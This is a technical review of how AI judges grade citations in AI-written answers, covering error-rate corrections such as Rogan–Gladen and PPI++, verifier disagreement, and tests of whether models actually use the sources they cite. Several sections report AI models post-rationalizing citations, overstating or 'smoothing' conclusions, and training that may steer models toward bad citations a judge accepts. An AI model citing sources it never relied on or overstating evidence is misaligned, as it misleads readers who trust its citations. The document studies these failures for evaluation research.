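Researchers chose GPT-5.4 from three candidates as the judge for *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal research. Its pass rate was closest to that of three attorneys, and its errors were fairly balanced, with 5.6% false positives and 7.0% false negatives. Balance was especially important because a response earns credit only if it passes every item in its rubric, and there were about eight items per response. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that wrongly failed 5% of good items would fail about a third of the responses that deserved to pass.

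### The reported rate and its correction

If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-flag rate, the share of citations that the judge flags is

*q* = *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f* = *f* + *b*(*c* − *f*)

For the judge from earlier examples, which catches 80% of bad citations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, this gives:

| True rate of bad citations | Reported rate | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
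| 2% | 6.5% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 92% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 87.5% |

When 2% of citations are bad, the judge agrees with people on nearly 95% of citations but reports more than three times as many bad ones as there are. At 20%, agreement is lower, but false flags and misses cancel out, so the reported rate is correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that every imperfect judge that does better than chance has a rate at which this happens. In the terms used here, that rate is *f* / (*f* + 1 − *c*), and the judge overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. This also makes improvements look smaller. A system that cuts its bad citations from 10% to 2% appears to cut them only from 12.5% to 6.5%.

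Solving the equation for *b* gives the standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

If the judge flags 12.5% of the citations, the corrected rate is (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 10%. If it flags 6.5%, the corrected rate is 2%.

When bad citations are rare, the corrected rate of bad citations depends almost entirely on the judge's false-flag rate. Suppose the 5% false-flag rate comes from a validation sample in which the judge flagged 9 of 180 good citations. The interval for the true false-flag rate runs from about 3% to 9%. If the judge flags 6.5% of citations, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to nearly 5%.

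### The same citations under five verifiers

Goo and colleagues measured how much the reported rate of unsupported citations depends on the judge. They ran five automatic verifiers on the same citations, taken from answers by four open models used alone and with two research agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. The rate ranged from about 3% with the most lenient verifier to about 18% with the strictest. These extremes appear to come from different sets of answers, because the 3% is for models used alone and the agents' rates were a few points higher under every verifier. On identical answers, the rate was still three to six times as high with the strictest verifier as with the most lenient. Two papers using different verifiers could therefore report rates of 4% and 15% for equally good systems.

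Goo and colleagues attribute much of the increase to false flags, because the strict verifiers also rejected many supported claims on SciFact, the benchmark of human-labelled scientific claims. This suggests using each verifier's SciFact error rates to correct its rate on the agents' answers. Goo and colleagues do not make this calculation, but they report the necessary figures for the three verifiers they ran on 300 of the citations:

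| Verifier | False-flag rate, SciFact | Catch rate, SciFact | Share of the 300 flagged | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 10% | 54% | 4.3% | −14% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 92% | 6.7% | −126% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 75% | 97% | 17.7% | about −260% |

All three corrected rates are impossible. If GPT-4o had the same error rates on the agents' answers as on SciFact, it would have flagged at least 54% of the 300 citations (about 162), however many were bad, but it flagged only 20. Chance may explain the result for AttrScore, whose error rates on a larger SciFact sample give a corrected rate close to zero (−3%), but it can't explain the other two.

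One possible reason is that GPT-4o saw different amounts of text in the two tests. Goo and colleagues gave it full passages for the 300 citations after fixing a setup that had shown it only the beginning of each passage, but they do not say whether they reran SciFact after the fix. They warn that truncating passages this way inflates the unsupported rate severalfold, and similar truncation reversed the result of Cochran's study. Truncation is probably not the whole explanation, though, because DeBERTa read passages in overlapping windows and its SciFact rates transfer even less well.

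SciFact's claims also differ from the cited sentences in real answers. People wrote them, and checking them may take more inference than checking a sentence that a model wrote with the passage in its context. In SciFact, the passages contradict the unsupported claims, while many bad citations in real answers point to passages that lack the information. The false-flag and catch rates measured on SciFact may therefore be very different for other kinds of citations.

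Goo and colleagues demonstrate this for catch rates. AttrScore gives each citation a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers flagged every citation at or below a cutoff. They set the cutoff with split conformal prediction, which sorts the scores of known bad citations and picks a value just high enough to catch 90% of them, with a small adjustment for sample size. On average, the cutoff will also catch at least 90% of new bad citations if they resemble the known ones. The known ones were easy cases, in which the passage came from the right paper but did not contain the answer. The same cutoff caught only 37% of SciFact's contradicted claims. A cutoff high enough to catch 90% of those would have flagged about 46% of the citations in the agents' answers.

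They advise labeling at least 200 flagged citations from one's own system and recalculating the cutoff. But that sample would leave out every bad citation that scored above the current cutoff, so the new cutoff could never be higher than the old one. A random sample that includes passed citations would avoid this.

### Similar scores, opposite errors

Two judges can also have nearly the same accuracy score and err in opposite directions. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 claim-citation pairs from one long report, after inserting errors into about 60% of its claims. Each judge made 1,248 decisions, two per pair: whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Six language models proposed the reference labels, and a person reviewed them all and settled the 378 decisions on which the models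 disagreed.

The main score was F1, which combines the share of the judge's passes that are right with the share of good citations that it passes. On support, the judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with overlapping confidence intervals. But GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported citations and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. Only 18.4% of the citations were supported, and combining that share with the F1 scores gives the rest of the results:

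| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Supported citations wrongly flagged | 21 of 115 | 54 of 115 |
| Unsupported citations wrongly passed | 71 of 509 | 12 of 509 |
| Reported unsupported rate (true rate 82%) | 74% | 88% |

Kappas calculated from these counts match the published ones. F1 and kappa give little reason to prefer either judge, but the rates of unsupported citations they report are almost 15 points apart, one too low and the other too high. If 20% of citations were unsupported, the same error rates would lead GPT-5.4-mini to report 32% and GPT-OSS-120B 57%.

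Leung and colleagues are mainly concerned with training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A judge that passes bad citations therefore rewards the model for producing them, while one that rejects good citations gives the model less reason to cite correctly and may teach it to hedge or cite less. Leung and colleagues did not train any models, so these effects are predictions.

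They conclude that the judges' main fault is rejecting good citations, because the judges caught about 86% of even the subtlest edits. That is true of the error rates, but by count GPT-5.4-mini wrongly passed more than three times as many citations as it wrongly rejected, because this report contained so many bad ones. Average error rates may also understate the danger, since training can steer a model toward the kinds of bad citation that a judge accepts. Gao and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they used their grader to choose between answers.

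The study is weaker evidence about which judge is best. The reviewer worked from the models' proposed labels, and two of the judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had helped propose them. Each came first on one task. On the decisions the reviewer had to settle, Claude Opus 4.6's F1 for support fell from 0.75 to 0.67, while GPT-5.4-mini led with 0.78.

### When rankings survive

A judge with biased rates can still rank systems correctly. If its catch rate and false-flag rate are the same for every system, then

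reported gap = (*c* − *f*) × true gap

Suppose a judge flags 80% of bad citations and 5% of good ones. If 10% of one system's citations and 20% of another's are bad, the judge will report rates of 12.5% and 20%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, but the systems' order stays the same. The main drawback is that the judge has to grade almost twice as many citations as a perfect judge to show the difference with the same confidence.

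Results from *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of AI answers to German legal problems, fit this pattern. The judges differed in strictness, so the share of answers that passed depended on the judge, but the ranking of the systems was stable across judges. Subtracting each judge's average difference from blinded human graders largely restored the pass rates.

A simple judge can also be useful for ranking. Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, in *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, entered several judges in a challenge to reproduce a ranking of report-writing systems based on NIST assessors' annotations. Their best was a small DeBERTa model that checks whether the first document cited for a sentence entails it. Its Kendall's tau with the reference ranking was 0.56, the highest of any competing team, against 0.22 for ranking systems by answer length. A tau of 0.56 means that about 22% of system pairs are in the wrong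 order, if there are no ties. The larger DeBERTa model that Goo and colleagues tested rejected three-quarters of SciFact's supported claims, so a judge of this type could rank systems reasonably well even if it is very poor at estimating what share of citations are supported.

Rankings become unreliable when the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose systems A and B both have 10% bad citations and the judge catches 80% of them, but it wrongly flags 5% of A's good citations and 15% of B's. The judge will report bad-citation rates of 12.5% for A and 21.5% for B, a gap of 9 points between two equally good systems. Even if B had no bad citations, its reported rate would be 15%, still worse than A's. Yet with equal numbers of citations from each system, the judge would agree with the human labels on 89% of them.

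Such differences can arise if one system writes longer sentences or cites longer passages. A small validation sample will often miss them. With 50 good citations from each system, a standard test would detect the difference between error rates of 5% and 15% only about 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 140 good citations from each.

Having the judge grade more citations only makes the wrong answer look more certain. If the judge's false-flag rates were 5% for one system and 7% for another equally good one, their reported rates would be 12.5% and 14.3%. With 10,000 citations from each, a significance test would give a *p*-value of about 0.0002.

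Arawjo therefore warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores, however well the judge agrees with people. In simulations with numeric scores, the risk of a false finding peaked at "almost perfect" agreement for many of the agreement measures. Arawjo also describes a study with several judges, a held-out validation set and two human raters, in which a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant result that was entirely false.

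### Checking the difference itself

Another safeguard is to have people label a sample from each side of the comparison and see whether the difference reappears. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Citing Less Critically*, a study of how language models write about the work they cite. They removed citation sentences from 1,746 research papers on language processing and had six models write replacements. A judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then classified each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it. It labelled 19% of the human sentences as contrasting, but only 11% to 17% of the models'. This could mean that models are less critical, or that the judge reads their prose as more positive.

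Three annotators, who did not see the judge's labels, therefore labelled 90 of the human sentences and GPT-5.1's replacements for them. GPT-5.1 returned a sentence in 77 cases:

| | Contrasting: human → GPT-5.1 | Supporting: human → GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of annotators | 26% → 18% | 37% → 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% → 19% | 34% → 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (second judge) | 27% → 9% | 22% → 39% |

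Both changes appear in the human labels, and in each annotator's labels separately. But contrasting citations drop by 8 points in the annotators' labels and by 16 to 18 in the judges', so the judges' labels may overstate the drop. Gemini's kappa with the annotators' majority, 0.60 on human sentences and 0.51 on GPT-5.1's, would not have revealed this discrepancy on its own.

The way the researchers chose the sample may also account for part of the drop. It contained 30 human sentences of each type, so contrasting sentences were much more common than in the papers as a whole. Replacements for a group selected in this way would probably include fewer contrasting sentences even if models were as critical as people. The same selection should have lowered the share of supporting sentences too, but that share rose by 18 points. The rise is therefore better evidence that the models really do write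 more positively. (The limitations section still describes the labels as unvalidated, which contradicts the appendix that reports this check.)

### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

Researchers who have human labels for a random sample of the citations can estimate the rate of bad ones from those labels alone. Several recent methods add the judge's verdicts on the remaining citations to make the estimate more precise. The best known is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which measures the judge's net error on the sample and subtracts it from the judge's overall rate:

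estimate = judge's overall rate − (judge's rate on sample − people's rate on sample)

Suppose a judge flags 12.5% of the citations in a very large set. In a random sample of 200, it flags 28 (14%), and human annotators find 22 bad ones (11%). The judge's rate on the sample is 3 points too high, so subtracting 3 points from its rate on the full set gives an estimate of 9.5%. This is lower than the annotators' 11% because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a larger share of bad citations.

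A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts a weight, λ:

estimate = people's rate on sample + λ × (judge's overall rate − judge's rate on sample)

PPI++ is ordinary PPI when the weight λ is 1 and ignores the judge when λ is 0. The best λ depends on how well the judge's labels track the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that for binary labels PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as possible without further assumptions.

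Their variance formulas can be applied to the judge with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-flag rate. The table assumes 200 human labels and a very large number of judge verdicts. "Worth" is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge:

| Method | Margin if 10% are bad | Worth | Margin if 2% are bad | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points | 200 | ±1.9 points | 200 |
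| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.5 points | 172 | ±4.1 points | 44 |
| PPI | ±3.5 points | 280 | ±3.1 points | 77 |
| PPI++ | ±3.0 points | 372 | ±1.8 points | 244 |

At a base rate of 10%, PPI++ makes the unlimited judge verdicts worth 172 extra human labels. At 2%, they are worth only 44, and with the Rogan–Gladen correction or ordinary PPI it would be better to ignore the judge. (The figures for 2% are rough, because a sample of 200 would contain only about four bad citations.)

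The gain from PPI++ depends on the correlation *r* between the judge's labels and people's. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using for this purpose if *r*² is at least 0.4 and too poor if it is below 0.2. This judge meets the standard when 10% of citations are bad (*r*² = 0.46) but is too poor when 2% are (*r*² = 0.18). Lee and colleagues likewise found that, with the Rogan–Gladen correction, none of seven judges would have improved on human labels alone for Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of people's preferences between AI answers. GPT-4.1-mini did improve on human labels alone on an easier benchmark.

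Correcting a judge's average does not make it better at telling good items from bad ones. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares a cheap judge with a stronger one on several qualities of AI answers. The cheap judge scored helpfulness too high, but its scores correlated with the stronger judge's at 0.81, so a simple adjustment removed much of the problem. Its verbosity scores carried almost no information, so no adjustment could fix them.

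Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works when the base rate changes, as long as the catch and false-flag rates stay the same. Suppose a team calibrates its judge on answers with 10% bad citations and then reuses the results for a new system with 2%. The judge flags 6.5% of the new citations, and the Rogan–Gladen correction correctly gives 2%. PPI would give 4%, and PPI++ about 6%, because both assume that the labelled sample comes from the same population as the rest. But, as the SciFact example shows, a judge's error rates can differ greatly from one set of citations to another.

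PPI and PPI++ do not need stable error rates, but they need a random sample from the set being measured. Labelling only the citations where the judge's verdict seems uncertain would break this requirement. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies these methods to AI evaluation assumes that earlier results do not influence which items people label next. Newer versions, including that paper's own method for ranking models, relax this assumption. These methods also treat the human labels as correct, so annotators' mistakes carry over into the estimate.

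Reusing one set of error rates is especially risky when comparing systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
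|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much worse. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a Youden's J (*c* − *f*) of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

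Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and treating a clear difference as a warning. The lack of a clear difference doesn't by itself justify sharing error rates. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0).

Even when a judge has the same J on two systems, its error rates can differ. If it catches 80% of system A's bad citations and wrongly flags 5% of its good ones, J is 0.75. J is also 0.75 if it catches 90% of system B's bad citations and wrongly flags 15% of its good ones. If 10% of each system's citations are bad, the judge reports rates of 12.5% for A and 22.5% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 10% and 23%. Fiedler's checklist also asks for the two error rates behind J, and reporting them separately for each system would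 expose this problem.

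## Support for a claim versus use of the source

Even perfect human labels, the target of the methods in the previous section, would show only whether the cited sources support a claim, not whether the model used them. Researchers often call both properties "faithfulness", and sometimes use the word for a third property.

### Three meanings of "faithfulness"

| Meaning | Question | What a checker needs |
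|---|---|---|
| Support | Does the cited passage back the claim? | The claim and the passage |
| Fair representation | Does the claim fit the source as a whole, including its caveats? | The claim and the full source |
| Faithful use | Did the model rely on the source when it wrote the claim? | Evidence of how the model produced the answer |

In most of the work described so far, "faithfulness" means that the cited text supports the claim. Goo and colleagues' verifiers, for example, compare a sentence with a passage. A claim can pass that test and still misrepresent its source if the source's next paragraph adds an important exception.

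*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) separates support, which it calls citation correctness, from use. It calls a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. Use does not guarantee support, because a model can rely on a document and misread it.

Research on explaining models' decisions already made a similar distinction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Wallat and colleagues treat a citation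 as a kind of explanation by the model of its own answer, and on that view a support label measures plausibility.

### The argument from identical pairs

The argument that support labels cannot measure use has three premises:

1. Annotators see only the claim and the cited passage.
2. A model that read the passage first and a model that attached it afterwards can produce the same claim-citation pair.
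3. Annotators give identical pairs the same labels on average.

If all three hold, no statistic computed from the labels can tell the two models apart.

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the second premise with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One model takes its answer from a document that names Berlin. Another writes "Berlin" based on its training data, then looks for a document that agrees. Both cite the same document for the same sentence. Wallat and colleagues call the second pattern post-rationalization.

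Suppose two systems produce the same 1,000 pairs of claims and cited passages, and the passage supports the claim in 900 of them. One system took every claim from the cited passage, while the other wrote 600 of the claims from memory. Annotators are given only the pairs, so they would mark about 900 as supported for each system. The citation judge is given the same information, so its verdicts and its kappa with the annotators would also be the same for both systems, apart from random variation. Labelling 100 times as many pairs would narrow the confidence intervals but would not distinguish the systems.

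Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, likewise point out that the sources that corroborate an output would also corroborate it if another model had produced it. They contrast corroboration with contributive attribution, where the aim is to find the training data that influenced a particular model.

### Testing the premises

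The first premise describes common practice, and researchers could change that practice by showing annotators a log of what the system searched for and read. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines such logs for two models with web search. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). For the rest, the models had at most the snippets from their search results, which had a median length of 585 characters for Luna.

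A log of the pages a model opened can rule out some kinds of use. If the model never opened a page, it can't have taken a detail from the bottom of that page during the search. But the search snippet may have contained the evidence for the claim, and a model that opens a page may not use its contents. Annotators could also compare the model's answers with and without the source, but their evidence about use would then come from that experiment rather than from reading the claim and passage.

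The second premise is only that the two kinds of model *can* produce the same pairs. Citations that a model attaches afterwards may support their claims less often, in which case support would be some evidence of use. Suppose a model used the source for 60% of its citations, and that the cited passage supports the claim for 95% of those but only 70% of the others. A "supported" label would then raise the probability of use from 60% to 67%, and an "unsupported" label would lower it to 20%. But this calculation requires knowing how often used and unused sources support their claims, which takes a separate test of use.

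*SelfCite* (2025) provides some evidence that a source's influence on a model's output helps predict whether it supports the claim. The researchers had a model propose several citations and chose among them by how much the model's output depended on the cited text, which raised the F1 score for citation quality from 73.8 to 77.5. This link could weaken if developers train a model on support verdicts, because such training also rewards the model for finding a matching passage after writing the claim.

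Wallat and colleagues describe "generate-then-retrieve" systems, in which the model writes an answer and a later step searches for documents that support it. Because the search comes after the answer, the citations can't show which sources the model used, however good they are. A developer who knows that a system works this way can conclude this without any labels.

Blinding protects the third premise. Without blinding, annotators might label identical pairs differently, but the difference in labels still wouldn't show which system had used its sources.

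Even if the argument is sound, its conclusion may not matter to every reader. Someone checking a drug dose needs the cited guideline to be reliable and to support the dose, but doesn't need to know whether the model got the dose from the guideline or from memory.

Whether the system used the source matters more to readers who don't check every citation but take citations as a sign that the system works from its sources. It also matters to a developer who corrects an error in a document and expects the system's answers to change. A model that answers from memory may cite well on familiar topics, where its memory matches the documents, and do worse on recent events. Wallat and colleagues are especially concerned about law and medicine, where the documents are complex and support is hard to check.

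### The experiment behind "up to 57%"

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by planting words in documents. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. For each question, the model received five passages of about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) each.

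The researchers collected the model's cited answers, took a short cited phrase from each, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. They then ran the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase. A phrase without context is poor evidence, so they treated a citation to the altered document as a sign that the model was matching words.

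They altered three kinds of document:

| Document that received the phrase | Question-answer pairs | Model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| Document the model had predicted to be relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The abstract summarizes this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". That figure is the share of altered cases in which Command R+ cited the planted document, for the type of document it cited most often. It is not the share of the model's ordinary citations that were unfaithful.

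The percentages also appear to leave out the many pairs in which the original phrase did not reappear in the new answer. The 12% is 116 out of the 936 pairs in which it did reappear, which are about 70% of all 1,344 pairs. The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of pairs across the three conditions, so if the 57% was calculated the same way, it corresponds to roughly 36% to 40% of the 702 pairs.

The gap between 12% and 57% also has more than one explanation. The model may be more willing to cite a document on the right topic. But a relevant document may also have supported the statement before anyone altered the document, in which case citing it would be reasonable. Wallat and colleagues call their analysis limited and say researchers need to test more models and datasets. They also point out that the test assumes adding irrelevant text does not change how the model arrives at its answer.

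### The 2026 reproduction

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. As a control, they ran the same altered context without the planted words and subtracted the rate at which the model cited the document anyway.

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

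The control made little difference in the main condition, where the words went into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. Removing them restores the original input, and the model picks its most likely token at every step, so it repeats its original answer and the control rate is zero by design. For passages taken from unrelated questions, the control produced only 17 citations in 7,625 runs.

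Khan and Bhuyan also planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. They had chosen only passages that the model cited before the change, so the rate started at 100%. After the change, the model cited 79% to 90% of them somewhere in its new answer. Planting the words therefore lowered the rate, and the high figure is not evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the matching claim, the planted words accounted for 11% to 20%.

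Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The table shows how often the planted words moved a citation. The first four columns of results are for retrieved passages that the model had not cited, and the last is for unrelated passages:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search | Qwen2.5, unrelated passage |
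|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 2.1% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Qwen2.5 results on them as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That matches the results on Natural Questions and HAGRID, but pooling all three datasets gives 145 unfaithful citations out of 1,123, or about one in eight. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has much lower rates, so a model's rate on one collection can't be taken as its rate in general.

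The unrelated passages give a more cautious estimate, with a pooled rate of about 8% for the three Wikipedia datasets, because they almost never support the claim already. For 37% of the Natural Questions items, all five retrieved passages came from the same article, so the planted words may sometimes have landed in a passage that already supported the claim.

None of the three trained agents was detectably better than the original model. R-Search was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth (interval 1.2 to 4.8). Khan and Bhuyan attribute these results to rewards that did not depend on whether a citation pointed to the passage the answer came from.

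The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it does not rule out smaller improvements. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the interval runs from a 6.9-point improvement, which would almost halve the rate, to a 4.2-point deterioration. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although they were trained to run their own searches. Their citations might be better or worse when they search for themselves.

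### What a moved citation shows

When the planted words move a citation, they show that a passage's wording can determine which source the model cites. They don't show where the answer came from. In the Heath Ledger case, only the citation changed. The model may have read the answer in the Ledger passage both times, or known it from training both times.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a flagged citation might instead be a clumsy attempt to follow their prompt, which told the model to answer using only the numbered passages. After the planting, the altered passage does contain some of the claim's words. They did not check a sample of flagged cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

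The citations that did not move may also be unfaithful. The planted text was a crude four-word addition at the end of a passage, and a model could ignore it and still attach its citations afterwards. The one-in-seven result is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of citations whose sources the model didn't use.

Wallat and colleagues regard passing their test as one necessary condition for faithful citation. Another is that the model should change its statement or switch to other evidence, including its memory, if someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document. Failing such a test is evidence against faithful use, but passing does not establish it.

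### What removing a source shows

Removing the cited source and asking the model again seems to be a more direct test of whether the model used it. If the answer changes, the model apparently needed the source. But the test can miss a source the model used, because the same fact often appears in several places and removing one of them then leaves the answer unchanged.

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in long documents with charts and tables. In one report, a survey result of 92% appears four times, in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. Hiding the chart on page 7 leaves three other places to find the number.

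They took questions that models had answered correctly and hid either the locations listed in the benchmark or every copy they had found. The last column is a comparison group of facts whose key wording appeared only in the listed location:

| Model | Questions with copies | Still correct, listed locations hidden | Still correct, all copies hidden | Still correct, no copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
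| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 11% |

GPT-6.1 Sol answered 94% of the questions when only the listed locations were hidden and 53% when every copy of the fact was hidden, so for many questions it depended on the fact being in the document. The 94% alone could suggest that it hardly used the document. The samples are small, but the two conditions differ by at least 40 points for every model.

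Yuan and colleagues separate three questions. Hiding one location tests whether the answer depends on that location, and hiding every copy of the fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact being in the document. Neither test answers the third question, which is which copy the model read. If passages A and B both contain the fact and the model cites A, removing A will not change the answer, whether the model had read A or B.

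If a model reads a fact in a source but also memorized it in training, it will give the same answer even after every written copy is removed. The 53% for GPT-6.1 Sol may include answers from memory, lucky guesses and answers from copies that the researchers missed. An unchanged answer shows that the model could produce it without the source, but the model may still have used the source when it was available.

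Changes in the output can also mislead. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) removed documents one at a time for a question about whether two film-makers had the same nationality. The model had cited the right documents, but removing one of them had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the output noticeably. This result may overstate the mismatch between citation and influence, because the measure counts changes in wording and sets the cutoff for "influential" at the median for each question, unless that falls below a fixed minimum. It will therefore usually mark about half the documents as influential, even if their effects are small. Faizan and Alharthi also warn that a "low influence" result does not prove that a document had no effect, because a document can shift the model's probabilities without changing its output.

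### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that inputs and outputs alone cannot reveal faithful use, and that researchers need to examine the computation itself. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. In one run, the model received a document that answered the question, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and usually added a citation. In the other, it received an irrelevant document and usually didn't.

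They then measured how far each copied part moved the model toward starting a citation instead of ending the sentence. If *d* is the model's preference for starting a citation,

score = (*d* patched − *d* irrelevant) / (*d* relevant − *d* irrelevant)

A score of 1 means that copying one part fully restored the model's tendency to cite, and 0 means that it had no effect.

No single part of the model controlled citation. An early step seemed to mark that the same name ("Uganda") appeared in both the document and the question, and later parts passed this signal on. The model's internal state at the answer ("Kampala") was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model's citation relies heavily on shallow matching of names. When they made the parts they had identified 20% stronger, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed.

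This is good evidence about what triggers a citation in this model, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say whether that process overlaps with the one that produces citations. They also tested one small model on one document at a time, with very short factual questions. A research agent that reads dozens of pages may behave differently.

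Even a complete trace might not give a yes-or-no answer to whether a model used a source, because the model can take a date from a document and the rest of the sentence from memory. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness, because no explanation will reflect a model's reasoning perfectly and a counterexample to complete faithfulness is too easy to find.

### A passage that leaves out the caveat

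Pairwise labels can also miss problems unrelated to the model's internal process. Suppose a study reports that a drug lowered blood pressure and, two pages later, that it had no effect in patients over 65. An answer states that the drug lowers blood pressure and cites the paragraph with the main result. Annotators who see only that paragraph will correctly label the claim as supported, but a reader of the whole study would want to know about the exception.

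Singha Roy and colleagues found a similar case in a report on image generators. The report concluded that models that treat images as sequences of tokens look more promising than designs built around Stable Diffusion. One of its sources, a paper on the token-based model Emu3, reports that Emu3 beat SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, in human evaluations, but a table in the same paper shows that Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automatic benchmark.

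They call this kind of overstatement "smoothing" and measure it by checking a report's main conclusions against everything the report cites. One language model collects evidence for a conclusion, another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it, and a judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers consider a conclusion materially misleading if it scores 3 or higher, as between 23% and 93% of conclusions did across seven systems and four sets of questions.

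To check the judge, two people scored 73 of the conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time, and the judge matched one annotator's score 56% of the time. That annotator gave a 3 or higher to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored 3 or higher. The true rates may therefore be lower than the reported ones, unless the judge missed about as many smoothed conclusions as it wrongly flagged.

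Some of the smoothing seems to come from how little the agents read. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports with the full text of the cited documents and an instruction to match the strength of their claims to the evidence:

| Conclusions scoring 3 or higher | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instruction only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
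| Both | 12% | 25% |

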